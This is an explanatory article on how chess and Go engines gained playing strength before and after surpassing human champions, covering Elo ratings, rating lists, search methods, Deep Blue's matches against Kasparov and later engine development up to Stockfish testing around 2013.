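# How fast chess and Go engines improved before and after they surpassed human champions

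## How playing strength is measured, and when an engine counts as better than humans

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no hidden information or chance. In chess, each side tries to trap the other's king. In Go, the players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than the opponent. An engine is a program that plays chess or Go. Chess engines overtook the best human players between 1997 and 2006, and Go engines did so in 2016 and 2017. Both kinds have kept improving since, with no stronger player to learn from. Whether they improved faster before or after overtaking humans depends a good deal on how one measures strength and when one thinks they overtook humans.

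### What an engine does

An engine picks its moves by combining search with evaluation. Evaluation gives a position a number without looking ahead. Search plays out possible moves and replies, then evaluates the positions at the end of those lines. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives the customary chess values as 100 for a pawn, 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, about 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen, with adjustments for factors such as king safety.

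Suppose material is equal and White's queen (worth, say, 900 points) can capture a pawn (100) defended by another pawn. An engine that evaluates the position right after the capture finds White 100 points ahead and takes the pawn. If it searches one move further, it finds the recapture, which leaves White 800 points behind. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so the capture is worth −800, and almost any quiet move is better. Real engines search much deeper in the same way, alternating each side's best moves. They can get stronger by searching further in the same time, or by evaluating positions well enough to need less search. Go engines also combine search and evaluation, though a useful evaluation of a Go position proved far harder to write.

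### The Elo formula

Nobody can read an engine's strength off its code. It has to come from results, and the usual way of turning results into a number is the system that Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed for the US chess federation. FIDE, the World Chess Federation, adopted it around 1970. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the formula predicts the share of the points that the higher-rated player will score, with a draw counting as half a point:

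expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%. The expected score rises to 76% for a 200-point gap and 91% for a 400-point gap. The ratio between the two players' expected scores is 10^(d/400), where d is the rating gap, so every further 400 points multiplies the ratio by ten. On FIDE's scale, a beginner is rated about 800, a master 2200 and a grandmaster 2500. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

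The formula contains only the rating difference d, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. The level of the scale is therefore a convention. Equal gaps mean only equal odds. A player who climbs from 1000 to 1200 and one who climbs from 2600 to 2800 can each expect to score 76% against an opponent at their old rating, but they did not necessarily learn the same amount or eliminate the same number of mistakes.

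### Rating lists

Engines play each other far more often than they play people, and volunteers turn those games into rating lists. The oldest important list is from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which began rating engines in 1984. Its members ran 20-game matches on their home computers at the slow pace of human tournaments (40 moves in two hours). By the end of 1994 they had played more than 40,000 games. When they moved to faster machines, they played the new computers against the old ones to keep the list continuous.

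CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists) dates from 2005, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. CCRL gives all the engines in a match the same opening books and switches off learning from earlier games. The main list allows 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel i7-4770K processor, and testers adjust that limit for faster or slower computers (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). A rise on CCRL's list therefore comes mostly from better programs, whereas the top of the Swedish list rose partly because the computers got faster.

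The difference between ratings on two separate lists is meaningless, because each list describes only the games within its own group. CCRL warned in 2019 that even its own slow and fast lists were "not comparable to each other". De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, asked other chess programmers why Stockfish 17.1, a version of the leading open-source engine, stood near 3800 on CCRL's fast list and near 3600 on the slower one, assuming that one of them had to be wrong. John Kominek, who tests engines as a hobby, answered that both were right about their own groups, and that no games connected the two. In September 2026 CCRL had Stockfish 18 at 4093 on its list for Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in a shuffled order, and at 3829 on its list for a related variant, but this 264-point gap does not measure a difference in strength because both ratings belong to the same engine.

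In January 2023, Kominek ran an experiment in which many engines played one another at up to 2^18 nodes per move (about 262,000; a node is one position that the engine examines). Above that budget, each version of Stockfish played only against itself, with more nodes for one side. Stockfish 10 and 11 ended up rated above 4000, while versions 12 to 15.1, which are much stronger, levelled off around 3600. Stockfish 10 was even rated above Stockfish 11, yet when Kominek matched the two directly at 2^29 nodes per move, Stockfish 11 scored 55.6% over 648 games. The newer versions could always draw some of their games against a stronger opponent, which limited the measured rating gaps. A test between two versions of one engine can thus show a large rating gap that has little to do with how either would perform against other opponents.

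How much engines seem to have improved also depends on the rating list. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Kaufman compared CCRL with CEGT, another list that volunteers started in 2005. The two agree for engines rated around 3500, but CCRL rates engines at the level of strong human amateurs some 200 to 250 points higher, which Kaufman attributes to the lists' different statistical programs. Deep Fritz 10, from the engine family that beat the world champion in 2006, is rated 2830 on CCRL and 2659 on CEGT. The best engines in 2020 were rated 3500, a gain of 670 points on CCRL and 841 on CEGT. The CEGT gain is about a quarter larger, mostly because of the statistical methods.

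### The tie to human ratings

SSDF tried to put its engines on a human scale. Its members entered computers in serious tournaments, collected several hundred games against people, and set the level of the whole list to fit those results. They used Swedish ratings, which ran about 150 points below American ones. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* lists seven reductions to the list's level between 1985 and 2000, totaling about 280 points. The largest, in 2000, lowered every computer's rating by 100 points because ratings at the top of the list were too high compared with those of humans.

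Seven corrections in the same direction may only mean that the list started too high, but they also fit a common suspicion among engine testers that a point gained against other engines is worth less than a point gained against people. One contributor to *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* converts ratings with the formula FIDE = 0.70 × CCRL + 840, which leaves 2800 unchanged and turns 3600 into 3360. In the discussion *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019), Larry Kaufman proposed shrinking rating gaps to about 85% of their size for CCRL's slow list and 70% for the fast one. Computer Chess Index (2026), which enters engines on the public chess server Lichess, finds that one Lichess point is worth about 1.8 of its own. These figures differ, as I would expect given how different the player pools are, but they are all consistent with the testers' suspicion.

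All these conversions rely on engines that people could still play on roughly level terms. Around 1995, SSDF was already finding such games harder to arrange as the programs improved. Regan counted only a few hundred games in all the notable matches between humans and computers over forty years, with at most a dozen for any one version of a machine. More games would hardly help now, because the Elo formula predicts that a human rated 2850 would score about 1.3 points in 100 games against an engine rated 3600, and about 0.4 against one rated 3800. Even a very long match could barely distinguish the two engines. SSDF treated any match across a rating gap of more than 400 points as uninformative. Today's engines can be compared with human ratings only through a chain of older engines, and any stretching of the rating scale accumulates along that chain.

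### Go ranks

Go players had their own ranking scale long before Elo. Amateur ranks run from around 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, so a 3 dan can give a 1 dan two stones and still win half the games. The European Go Federation converts the ranks to Elo-style ratings, with 20 kyu at 100, 1 kyu at 2000, 1 dan at 2100 and 7 dan at 2700. Professional ranks are much closer together, starting at 2700 for 1 dan and rising 30 points per rank to 2940 for 9 dan.

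These points are on a different scale from chess points. Under the Federation's version of the formula, a 1 kyu is expected to score 71% against a 2 kyu, who is rated 100 points lower, while the chess formula gives 64% for the same gap. Between stronger Go players, a 100-point gap predicts a still higher score. A game of Go is also longer, at about 240 moves counting both sides against 80 in chess, which gives the better player more chances to exploit errors. Go engines that gain twice as many points as chess engines over some period have therefore not necessarily improved twice as much.

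### Three tests for the crossing

| Test | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Winning one match against a leading player | 1997: Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ | 2016: AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| Holding a higher rating than any human | 2006: Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list | 2017: AlphaGo, by inference from match results |
| Winning on ordinary hardware | 2006: Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 | 2017 at the earliest |

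A match has a clear date, but it is weak evidence of which player is stronger. Deep Blue, IBM's purpose-built chess machine, scored 58% against Kasparov in their six-game match in 1997, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of about 58 Elo points. SSDF held that even 40 games almost never settle which of two computers is better. Regan tried to get more information from the same games by rating the moves instead of the results. The engine Rybka 3 analyses each position, and a statistical model converts a player's errors into a rating. This method rates Deep Blue's play at 2850 ± 190 and Kasparov's at 2585 ± 260. These estimates favour Deep Blue, but their ranges overlap, and Regan concedes that the method measures similarity to Rybka 3.

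Ratings draw on many more games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses them to date the point when engines passed the best humans to 2006, when Rybka's rating of 2902 exceeded Kasparov's record of 2851 (and the 2882 that Carlsen reached later). But Rybka's margin over Kasparov was 51 points, and SSDF had subtracted 100 points from every rating on its list six years earlier. Without that correction, some engine would very probably have passed 2851 before 2006, so the date is less certain than it looks.

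The rating test needs an extra step for Go because AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's engine, played few public games. In May 2017 it won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, points out that a version DeepMind revealed that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, a lead of about 363 Elo points. Even if the May version had been 363 points weaker than Ke Jie, winning only 11% of their games, the October version would have been his equal. This argument assumes that a lead over an older version translates into the same lead over a human, which Kominek's experiment gives some reason to doubt, but because the May version beat Ke Jie, the conclusion could survive a large error in that assumption.

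The hardware test is whether superhuman play is available to anyone with a good computer, or only to the owner of one exceptional machine. Deep Fritz, a commercial program, beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006 under terms that favoured him. Kaufman recalled that Kramnik could see the engine's opening book during the game and had a copy of the program to practise against for months, so the score probably understates the engine's strength. AlphaGo's victories don't pass this test, because it ran on processors that Google had designed for its own use, and the public could not get the program.

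### Units of rate

The simplest way to state a rate of progress is in rating points per year on a single list. This figure reflects everything that changed in those years, including faster computers.

Measuring the points gained per doubling of computing power separates the effect of hardware from that of other improvements. SSDF found that doubling a computer's clock speed added about 70 points, enough for a 60% score against the same program at the old speed, and that this was about as true in 1995 as ten years earlier. In an older experiment, Ken Thompson played his chess machine Belle against itself at different search depths and found a gain of about 200 points for each extra ply, a ply being one move by one side. Regan estimates that an extra ply takes about six times the work for a search that skips only provably irrelevant moves. That would make about 77 points per doubling, close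 to SSDF's figure, although a later experiment with Belle found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven.

One can also count the years engines took to cover a given range of playing strength, which needs no common scale and so allows a comparison between the two games. For chess, AI Impacts counts about 49 years from beginner level in 1957 to the crossing in 2006, or 40 if the crossing is dated to 1997. For Go, Grace gives more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017. The starting points are uncertain. The chess figure rests on a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec that puts a 1957 program at about 800, and AI Impacts could not find Moravec's source for the number. Above the crossing, the end point is uncertain instead, because no human level marks where the range should stop.

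## Chess up to 1997: from the first programs to Deep Blue

### The first programs

Around 1957, IBM programmer Alex Bernstein and several colleagues wrote the first program that could play a complete game of chess. It ran on an IBM 704, one of the last vacuum-tube computers, and took about eight minutes to look four plies ahead. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it considered only the seven moves that seemed most plausible at each step. That left at most 7 × 7 × 7 × 7, or 2,401, final positions, which it scored for material, mobility, control of squares and the defence of the king.

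Bernstein thought the program played "a sort of respectable beginner's game", according to *The History of Computer Chess, Part 4*. His remark is about the best support for the rating of 800 on the chart in Moravec's *Robot* (1998). AI Impacts found a second chart, also unsourced, that rates a machine above 1000 around 1950. That is hard to believe, because Alan Turing was still working out his program's moves by hand at about that time. An error of 200 points in the 1956 rating would matter little, because Moravec's line climbs about 1,900 points, from 800 in 1956 to just over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year.

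Mac Hack, written by a group at MIT in the 1960s, was stronger than every earlier program and most casual players, according to *Computer Chess and Search*, but it drew one game and lost four in its first tournament. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in the next ten years. He won the bet in 1978 with a 4½–1½ victory over the program Chess 4.7. The timeline in *Chess and Informatics* lists that match as the first in which a computer won a game against a master. Grandmasters first lost to computers in 1988, and the computer Deep Thought beat Levy decisively about a year later, according to *Computer Chess History*.

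### Alpha-beta search

Bernstein's way of saving time was risky because if the right move came eighth on the program's list, the program never examined it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, saw the program while Bernstein was still working on it and suggested a way to skip moves without that risk. Bernstein was unconvinced, but the method, alpha-beta search, became the core of the strongest chess programs for decades.

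Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The numbers below are the evaluations of the nine resulting positions, and higher numbers are better for White.

| White's move | After Black's 1st reply | After the 2nd | After the 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 9 |

Black will pick the lowest number in each row. Move A is therefore worth 3, B is worth 2 and C is worth 4, so White should play C. A plain search evaluates all nine positions to find this out. Alpha-beta search goes through them in order and remembers what White can already be sure of:

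1. It evaluates all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees White a score of 3.
2. It evaluates the first reply to B and gets 2. Black could choose this reply, so B can't be worth more than 2. White already has something better, and the program skips the other two replies.
3. It evaluates the first reply to C and gets 6, which is better than 3, so it has to carry on. The other replies give 4 and 9. C is worth 4, and White plays it.

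The program has evaluated seven positions instead of nine. If it had started with C, it would have needed only five, because the first reply to A (3) and the first reply to B (2) would each have been enough to reject that move. "Alpha" is the score that White is already sure of. "Beta" is the equivalent for Black, and in deeper searches the program uses it to skip White's moves in positions that Black would never allow. With either kind of skipping, the program arrives at the same score as a plain search would.

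The saving is small here but very large in a deep search. The program has to check every reply to C to establish that it is worth 4, but it needs only one good reply to reject A or B. In a deeper search, these two situations alternate from ply to ply. If the program always looks at the best move first, the number of positions multiplies only at every second ply, so the total is roughly the square root of the number in a full search.

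A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so an exhaustive search four plies ahead evaluates 35⁴ positions, or about 1.5 million. In the best case, alpha-beta search can look equally far ahead by evaluating only 2 × 35² − 1 positions, or 2,449, and can look eight plies ahead with about 3 million, twice as many as the exhaustive four-ply search. Bernstein's program evaluated 2,401 positions to look four plies ahead, almost as many as alpha-beta's best case, even though it ignored four fifths of the legal moves.

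A program can't know the best move before it searches, but it can guess well. It searches one ply deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the moves that did best in the previous round. It also tries moves that have just refuted similar lines. Regan thinks programs can often get close to the best case with such methods. The square root of 35 is about 6, so each extra ply then takes about six times the work. Programs save more work by storing the scores of positions in memory, as Mac Hack already did, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position.

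### Belle and the value of speed

By the 1970s, some programmers wanted chess programs to recognise patterns and form plans as people do, while others preferred brute force, searching every move as deeply as the machine allowed. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, favoured brute force. In 1977 he and Joe Condon built Belle, a chess-only computer, at Bell Laboratories. By 1980 it could examine 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, and it cost $17,000. Bernstein's earlier program had examined about five a second, based on 2,401 final positions in eight minutes.

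Belle won the world computer championship in 1980. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer writes in *(Game-)tree searcher search* that it became the first machine to earn the US title of master, in 1983, but *Chess and Informatics* dates another program, Cray Blitz, reaching a master's rating to 1981.

Thompson used Belle to measure how much deeper search improved its play. In the first experiment, he matched versions that searched three to eight plies against versions one ply deeper or shallower, for 20 games per match. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5½ against the five-ply version. An extra ply added 246 rating points on average. In the second experiment, versions that searched four to nine plies each played 20 games against every other version, and the average gain per extra ply was 217 points.

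The first result agreed well with a rule of thumb from Monty Newborn, another chess programmer, that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points. If an extra ply takes 5.5 times the work, it requires about two and a half doublings of speed and should add about 250 points. In the second experiment, however, the gains were smaller than this rule implies once the versions were rated above roughly 2000.

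But 20 games are too few to establish any of this. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, estimates the standard error of a score w over n games as

√(w(1 − w)/n)

The five-ply version of Belle scored 72.5% against the four-ply version. The standard error of that score is 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 92%, which corresponds to a gain of about 20 to 430 rating points for the extra ply. Three other groups repeated the experiment with their own programs between 1990 and 1997 and measured gains of about 195 to 232 points per ply, but none played more than 80 games per match. Heinz found none of the results statistically significant.

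Heinz then played 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a commercial program, with at least 1,050 in each match. The version searching seven plies was 169 points stronger than the one searching six. The gain shrank steadily after that, and the step from eleven plies to twelve added only 84 points. From five plies to twelve, the deeper version consistently lost about 11% of its games, while its wins fell from 56% to 36% and its draws rose from 31% to 52%. These figures come from a single program, but they make it likely that the slowdown in Thompson's second experiment was real.

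Matches between versions of one program can also exaggerate the gains. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), by Neil Thompson (not the builder of Belle), Ge and Manso, compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the number of positions they examined. Ratings rose by 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, or about 73 per doubling. That is close to the 70 points the Swedish testers measured and well below Newborn's 100.

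Thompson and colleagues also calculate that computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings. I would not read this as the share of progress that came from hardware, because programs improved over the same decades that computers got faster, and the 88% includes the effect of any software improvement that kept pace with computing power.

### Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu, the engineer behind Deep Thought, writes in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999) that one of the original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle became a thousand times faster. Hsu and Murray Campbell moved to IBM to pursue this, and Joseph Hoane joined them there. By 1995 Campbell and Hoane had brought Deep Thought's successor close to the level of a strong grandmaster, rated 2600 or more, while Hsu spent more than three years designing a new chip.

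The chip in Deep Thought had 36,000 transistors and only generated moves. The chip in the 1997 version of Deep Blue had over a million, and could also evaluate positions and run an alpha-beta search. The machine had 480 of these chips, 16 in each of 30 connected computers. The computers searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the chips to search further. Together they examined about 200 million positions a second.

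Deep Blue was 1,250 times as fast as Belle, so Hsu got the thousandfold increase. If each extra ply requires searching six times as many positions, that speed adds about four plies. Belle could search eight, so Deep Blue would reach about 12. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson had roughly calculated that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title, though he didn't take the calculation very seriously.

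The increase in speed can also be used to check the rules of thumb. At 100 points per doubling, a machine 1,250 times as fast as Belle would be about 1,000 points stronger. Starting from a master's rating of 2200, that gives a rating of more than 3200, which should have been enough to beat Garry Kasparov easily. Thompson and colleagues report that the Deep Blue team had planned on only 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed. At that rate, the gain would be about 620 points and the rating near 2800, which fits the result much better, even without counting improvements in evaluation since Belle.

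Those improvements were considerable, because Hsu's team no longer believed speed was enough. In their design notes, they called chip speed "secondary". They tried to build in every evaluation term they could find in chess books, then added others to address the known weaknesses of computer play. Each term raised or lowered a position's score based on some feature, such as a rook with an open path or a king with few pawns in front of it. Regan mentions a less obvious one, "tempo", which measured a side's ability to make threats.

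Grandmasters helped correct the evaluation. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, played test games against the machine and looked for positions it misjudged. After Kasparov won the first match in 1996, the team redesigned the chip and increased the number of features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. Some of the new features addressed mistakes from the games against Kasparov and Benjamin.

Benjamin and three other grandmasters also wrote Deep Blue's opening book, the list of moves it could play at the start of a game without searching. Once the game left the book, the machine could still use a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games to give some preference to moves that strong players had chosen often and successfully.

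### The matches against Kasparov

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, but Kasparov won three of the other five and drew two, for a final score of 4–2. In the rematch in New York in May 1997, Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second. They drew the next three, and Deep Blue won the last game and the match, 3½–2½.

Heinz's formula gives a standard error of 20 percentage points for Deep Blue's 58% score in 1997. The 95% range runs from 19% to 98%, which is too wide to say anything useful. It is also somewhat too pessimistic, because the formula treats a draw as half a win and half a loss, and a match with three draws varies less than that. Allowing for the draws narrows the range to between 31% and 86%. Deep Blue might then have been 140 points weaker than Kasparov or 310 points stronger. (With only six games, even these limits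 are approximate.)

The two matches together don't settle the question either. Kasparov leads 6½–5½ over all twelve games, but the 1997 machine had more and newer chips and evaluated positions better. IBM declined another rematch and retired Deep Blue, so there are no later games to judge by. Nevertheless, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the 1997 match as the point at which chess programs became superhuman, nine years before the date AI Impacts gets from ratings.

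### What the programs took from people

People supplied nearly all the chess knowledge in these programs. They decided which features of a position mattered and roughly how much, and they chose the openings. In Bernstein's program they also decided which moves were plausible enough to consider. Deep Blue's use of grandmaster games came closest to imitating human players, but it affected only the early part of the game.

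Most of the playing strength nevertheless came from search. Ken Thompson's experiments are the clearest evidence, because the competing versions of Belle had the same evaluation and differed only in depth. At 246 points per ply, the eight-ply version was more than 1,200 points stronger than the three-ply version. Halving this figure to allow for Belle playing itself still leaves a gap as wide as that between an average club player and a master. Moravec also singled out a ten-millionfold increase in search speed over forty years as a cause of progress. Software written much later could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 processor, so faster search was not the only possible way to improve, but it was the one programmers knew at the time.

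Search also made it possible for the programs to outplay the people who wrote them. A programmer can write into the evaluation that an exposed king is bad without being able to tell, twelve plies in advance, which moves will expose it. Deep Blue applied thousands of such judgements to hundreds of millions of positions and played the move that came out best. An engine that learned only to predict grandmasters' moves would have had no comparable way to surpass them.

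For a few endings with very few pieces, Thompson calculated perfect play without any human standard, by working backwards from every possible checkmate. In the ending of king and queen against king and rook, the side with the queen normally wins. Thompson's tables showed that the defender could often move the rook away from the king and hold out for as many as 31 moves, although players had always believed that the two must stay close together. In the late 1970s, Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win this ending against Belle within the 50 moves that the rules allow. Browne failed at his first attempt, studied the ending, and captured the rook on move 50 of his second.

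## Chess from 1997 to 2017: improvement by testing engines against engines

### The last matches against people

Computers and the best human players were evenly matched for several years after Deep Blue's win in 1997. In *Man vs Machine*, the statistician Jeff Sonas (2003) examined every game he could find, except very fast ones, between leading programs and people rated 2700 or higher. The last seven matches had all been drawn, and neither side had won a match in five years. Sonas doubted that computers would inevitably overtake the best players, but a year later they had begun to win easily.

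| Date | Engine and opponent | Score, engine first | Engine's wins, losses and draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz, Vladimir Kramnik | 4–4 | 2, 2, 4 |
| January–February 2003 | Deep Junior, Garry Kasparov | 3–3 | 1, 1, 4 |
| November 2003 | X3D Fritz, Garry Kasparov | 2–2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| June 2005 | Hydra, Michael Adams | 5½–½ | 5, 0, 1 |
| November–December 2006 | Deep Fritz, Vladimir Kramnik | 4–2 | 2, 0, 4 |

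Kramnik nearly won his 2002 match against Fritz. The Dutch magazine Computable reported that he led 3–1 at the halfway point, after aiming for quiet positions where his advantage grew too slowly for Fritz's search to detect. He then blundered in game five and resigned game six in a position that Fritz probably could not have won. Human decisions also affected Kasparov's match with Deep Junior. FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003) reports that in the last game he gave up a rook for a lesser piece and a pawn, then offered a draw. Junior's programmers declined but changed their minds two moves later.

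After drawing with X3D Fritz, Kasparov said that programs had become stronger than Deep Blue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chess Match Ends in Tie*. Regan's method, which evaluates moves instead of results, rates the program 105 to 480 points above the human in all three drawn matches, though the method favours play that resembles an engine's.

In October 2004 Hydra, a purpose-built machine based in Abu Dhabi, and Fritz, running on a laptop, each scored 3½ out of 4 against leading grandmasters in Bilbao, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005). The following June, Hydra beat Adams, the world's number seven, in five games out of six. In ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005), Sonas estimated Hydra's performance rating at only about 2850 after allowing for the small number of games, and Deep Blue's in its win over Kasparov at 2806 by the same method. The chess writer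 Mig Greengard was more struck that Adams lost without blundering. But Adams had prepared little and had no copy of Hydra to practise against.

The combined results are stronger evidence than any one match. The engines scored 9 points out of 18 in the three matches of 2002 and 2003. From October 2004 to the end of 2006, they scored 26 out of 36, according to Regan's table. That total combines two team events in Bilbao, which they won 8½–3½ and 8–4, with the wins over Adams and Kramnik. A score of 72% corresponds to a lead of about 165 Elo points. Heinz's formula gives a 95% range of roughly 58% to 87% for the score, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the lead. However, the total mixes several engines and opponents, and it includes no games against Kasparov, who had retired in 2005.

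Ruslan Ponomariov's win against Fritz in Bilbao on 21 November 2005 is the last known human victory over a leading engine under normal tournament conditions. A year later in Bonn, Kramnik drew four games against Fritz and lost two, one of them by overlooking a mate in one move. During the other loss, in the final game, the grandmasters commentating were amused by Fritz's odd rook and bishop manoeuvres until they began to see the point of them (ChessBase, 2006).

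Such matches then stopped because hardly anyone doubted the outcome. Monty Newborn, who had helped organise the Bonn match, told *The New York Times*, "The science is done", according to Engadget. After Hydra's win, David Levy had predicted that spectators would lose interest and proposed that engines start with fewer pieces. In 2008 Vadim Milov, a grandmaster rated 2705, narrowly beat the engine Rybka in a set of such games, but lost 1½–½ when both sides started with all their pieces.

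### From special machines to home computers

Hydra was one of the last in the line of chess machines with special-purpose hardware that ran from Belle to Deep Blue. It had 32 processors, each with an extra chip programmed for chess, and calculated 200 million moves a second, according to ChessBase's *adams vs hydra the execution continues* (IEEE Spectrum counted 64 computers). That was about Deep Blue's speed. The Deep Fritz that beat Kramnik searched about 8 million positions a second on a computer with two Intel processors.

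In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth as many as Deep Blue. Regan rates its moves at 2905 ± 165, against 2850 ± 190 for Deep Blue in 1997. Pocket Fritz had an easier test because its opponents were much weaker than Kasparov, but the comparison still suggests that a strong program needed little raw speed by then.

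One reason was that ordinary processors had come to suit chess better. A chessboard has 64 squares, and a 64-bit processor handles numbers made of 64 ones and zeros. A program can use one number to mark the squares where White has pawns and another to mark the squares that a black knight attacks. A single operation then finds every pawn the knight could take. Regan thinks these "bitboards" reduced the advantage of special chess hardware. Three early versions of Rybka were rated 34, 19 and 32 points higher in 64-bit form, according to old CCRL figures that a contributor copied into Hair's forum discussion *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*. The margin of error on each rating was about 20 to 30 points.

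### Searching fewer moves

Examining fewer positions mattered more than processing each one faster. With alpha-beta search, each extra ply still took about six times as much work. Regan credits much of the later improvement in software to two methods that save more work by accepting a small risk of error.

Null-move pruning shortens the search by letting one side pass. Suppose the engine is about to search eight plies from a position in which White, to move, is a queen ahead. Black has a better alternative earlier in the line, so the engine only has to confirm that White's advantage is large enough for Black to avoid this position. It has White pass and searches perhaps five plies instead of eight. If White is still far ahead, a real move would almost certainly do at least as well, and the engine drops the line. If each additional ply multiplies the work by six, the shorter search takes 1/216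 of the work of the full one. The method fails in the rare positions where passing would be better than any available move. These occur mainly in endings, where programmers can switch it off.

Late-move reductions save work by searching unpromising moves less deeply. Out of 35 legal moves, the engine might search the first four to a depth of 12 plies and the other 31 to only eight. If one of those 31 does better than expected, the engine searches it again at full depth. A strong move that looks poor at first may therefore take longer to find, but the engine can still find it, whereas Bernstein's program discarded such moves for good.

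Regan estimates that reductions of this kind can bring the extra work per ply below a factor of two. At a factor of six, an eight-ply search takes about 1.7 million positions. At a factor of two, the same number is enough for almost 21 plies, although the engine examines most lines less deeply than that. In practice, these omissions didn't give more thorough engines the advantage. Regan cites a 2014 experiment by Albert Silver in which a modern engine on a smartphone decisively beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times as fast.

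### Tuning the evaluation by results

Programmers also stopped relying on chess books and grandmasters to decide how much each feature of a position was worth, and could instead estimate these values from the results of games. Regan found that human players' scores rise with Stockfish 7's evaluations along an S-shaped curve much like the one in the Elo formula. Suppose that on such a curve an advantage of half a pawn corresponds to a 57% score. If an engine rates a large group of positions as equal, but the side with two bishops scores 57% in them, the engine is undervaluing the pair of bishops by about half a pawn.

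A tuning program adjusts hundreds of weights in this way at once, to make the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Amir Ban, one of the programmers of Deep Junior, argued that evaluations that follow the curve give both the best predictions and the strongest play. Regan objects that better predictions need not mean stronger play, because an engine's choice of move depends only on which position gets the highest value. Multiplying every value by ten would ruin the predictions without changing any moves. A programmer therefore still has to play games to check whether the new weights help.

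### From Fruit to Stockfish

Until about 2005, commercial programs such as Shredder and Fritz were stronger than any free amateur engine. That year Fabien Letouzey published the full source code of Fruit, an engine nearly as strong as the commercial leaders, so any programmer could see how it worked. In December 2006 the journal of the International Computer Games Association (ICGA) referred to a "2005 revolution" involving Fruit, Zappa and Rybka. In the same issue, it named Deep Fritz "Overchampion" for beating Kramnik, but acknowledged that other programs might be as strong or stronger. Rybka very probably was, since CCRL had rated Rybka 1.2 at 2996 earlier that year, 118 points above Shredder 10, the next engine, and 147 above Fritz 9.

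Vasik Rajlich wrote Rybka and kept its code secret. In 2011 a panel of chess programmers concluded that he had copied parts of Fruit, and Rybka lost its world titles. But copying alone can't explain Rybka's strength, because it was much stronger than Fruit. Rybka 3 came out in 2008, the year in which AI Impacts found an unusual jump in ratings on the Swedish list. CCRL rated it 3229 on computers with four processor cores, 101 points above Rybka 2.3.2a and 152 above the nearest rival.

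The next leader was Houdini, another closed-source engine, written by Robert Houdart. Komodo, which Larry Kaufman helped write after working on Rybka 3, also reached the top group. Stockfish, which grew out of the open-source engine Glaurung in 2008, caught up with both. According to *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, Stockfish 5 was rated 3290 in 2014, 13 points above Houdini 4 and about 240 above the 2008 version of Rybka.

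CCRL's later retests of old engines on equal hardware allow a longer comparison. In the discussion *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, Fierz cited CCRL ratings of 2693 for Fruit 2.1, from 2005, and 3246 for the Stockfish of 2016. That is a gain of 553 points, or about 50 a year, without faster computers. Joost Buijs, another programmer in the discussion, thought that CCRL exaggerated such gaps and that its adjusted time limits did not suit every engine equally.

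### An old version in place of a teacher

Ten years after Joel Benjamin helped correct Deep Blue's evaluation, hardly any grandmaster could reliably do the same for the best engines. Programmers could still change one thing in an engine, play the new version against the old one, and keep the change if the new version won by more than chance would explain. They didn't need a player stronger than the engine to do this, or to know why a change worked.

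Developers needed many games to test a change, because by then most useful changes were small. A version that is 2 Elo points stronger than another has an expected score of 50.29%, or about 503 points from 1,000 games. In April 2013 Stockfish's developers tried a change that they called "very unorthodox" and measured a gain of 3.14 Elo points over 13,407 games. They kept the change, although the margin of error was 3.4 points, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20130403-1714*, so the true gain could have been zero.

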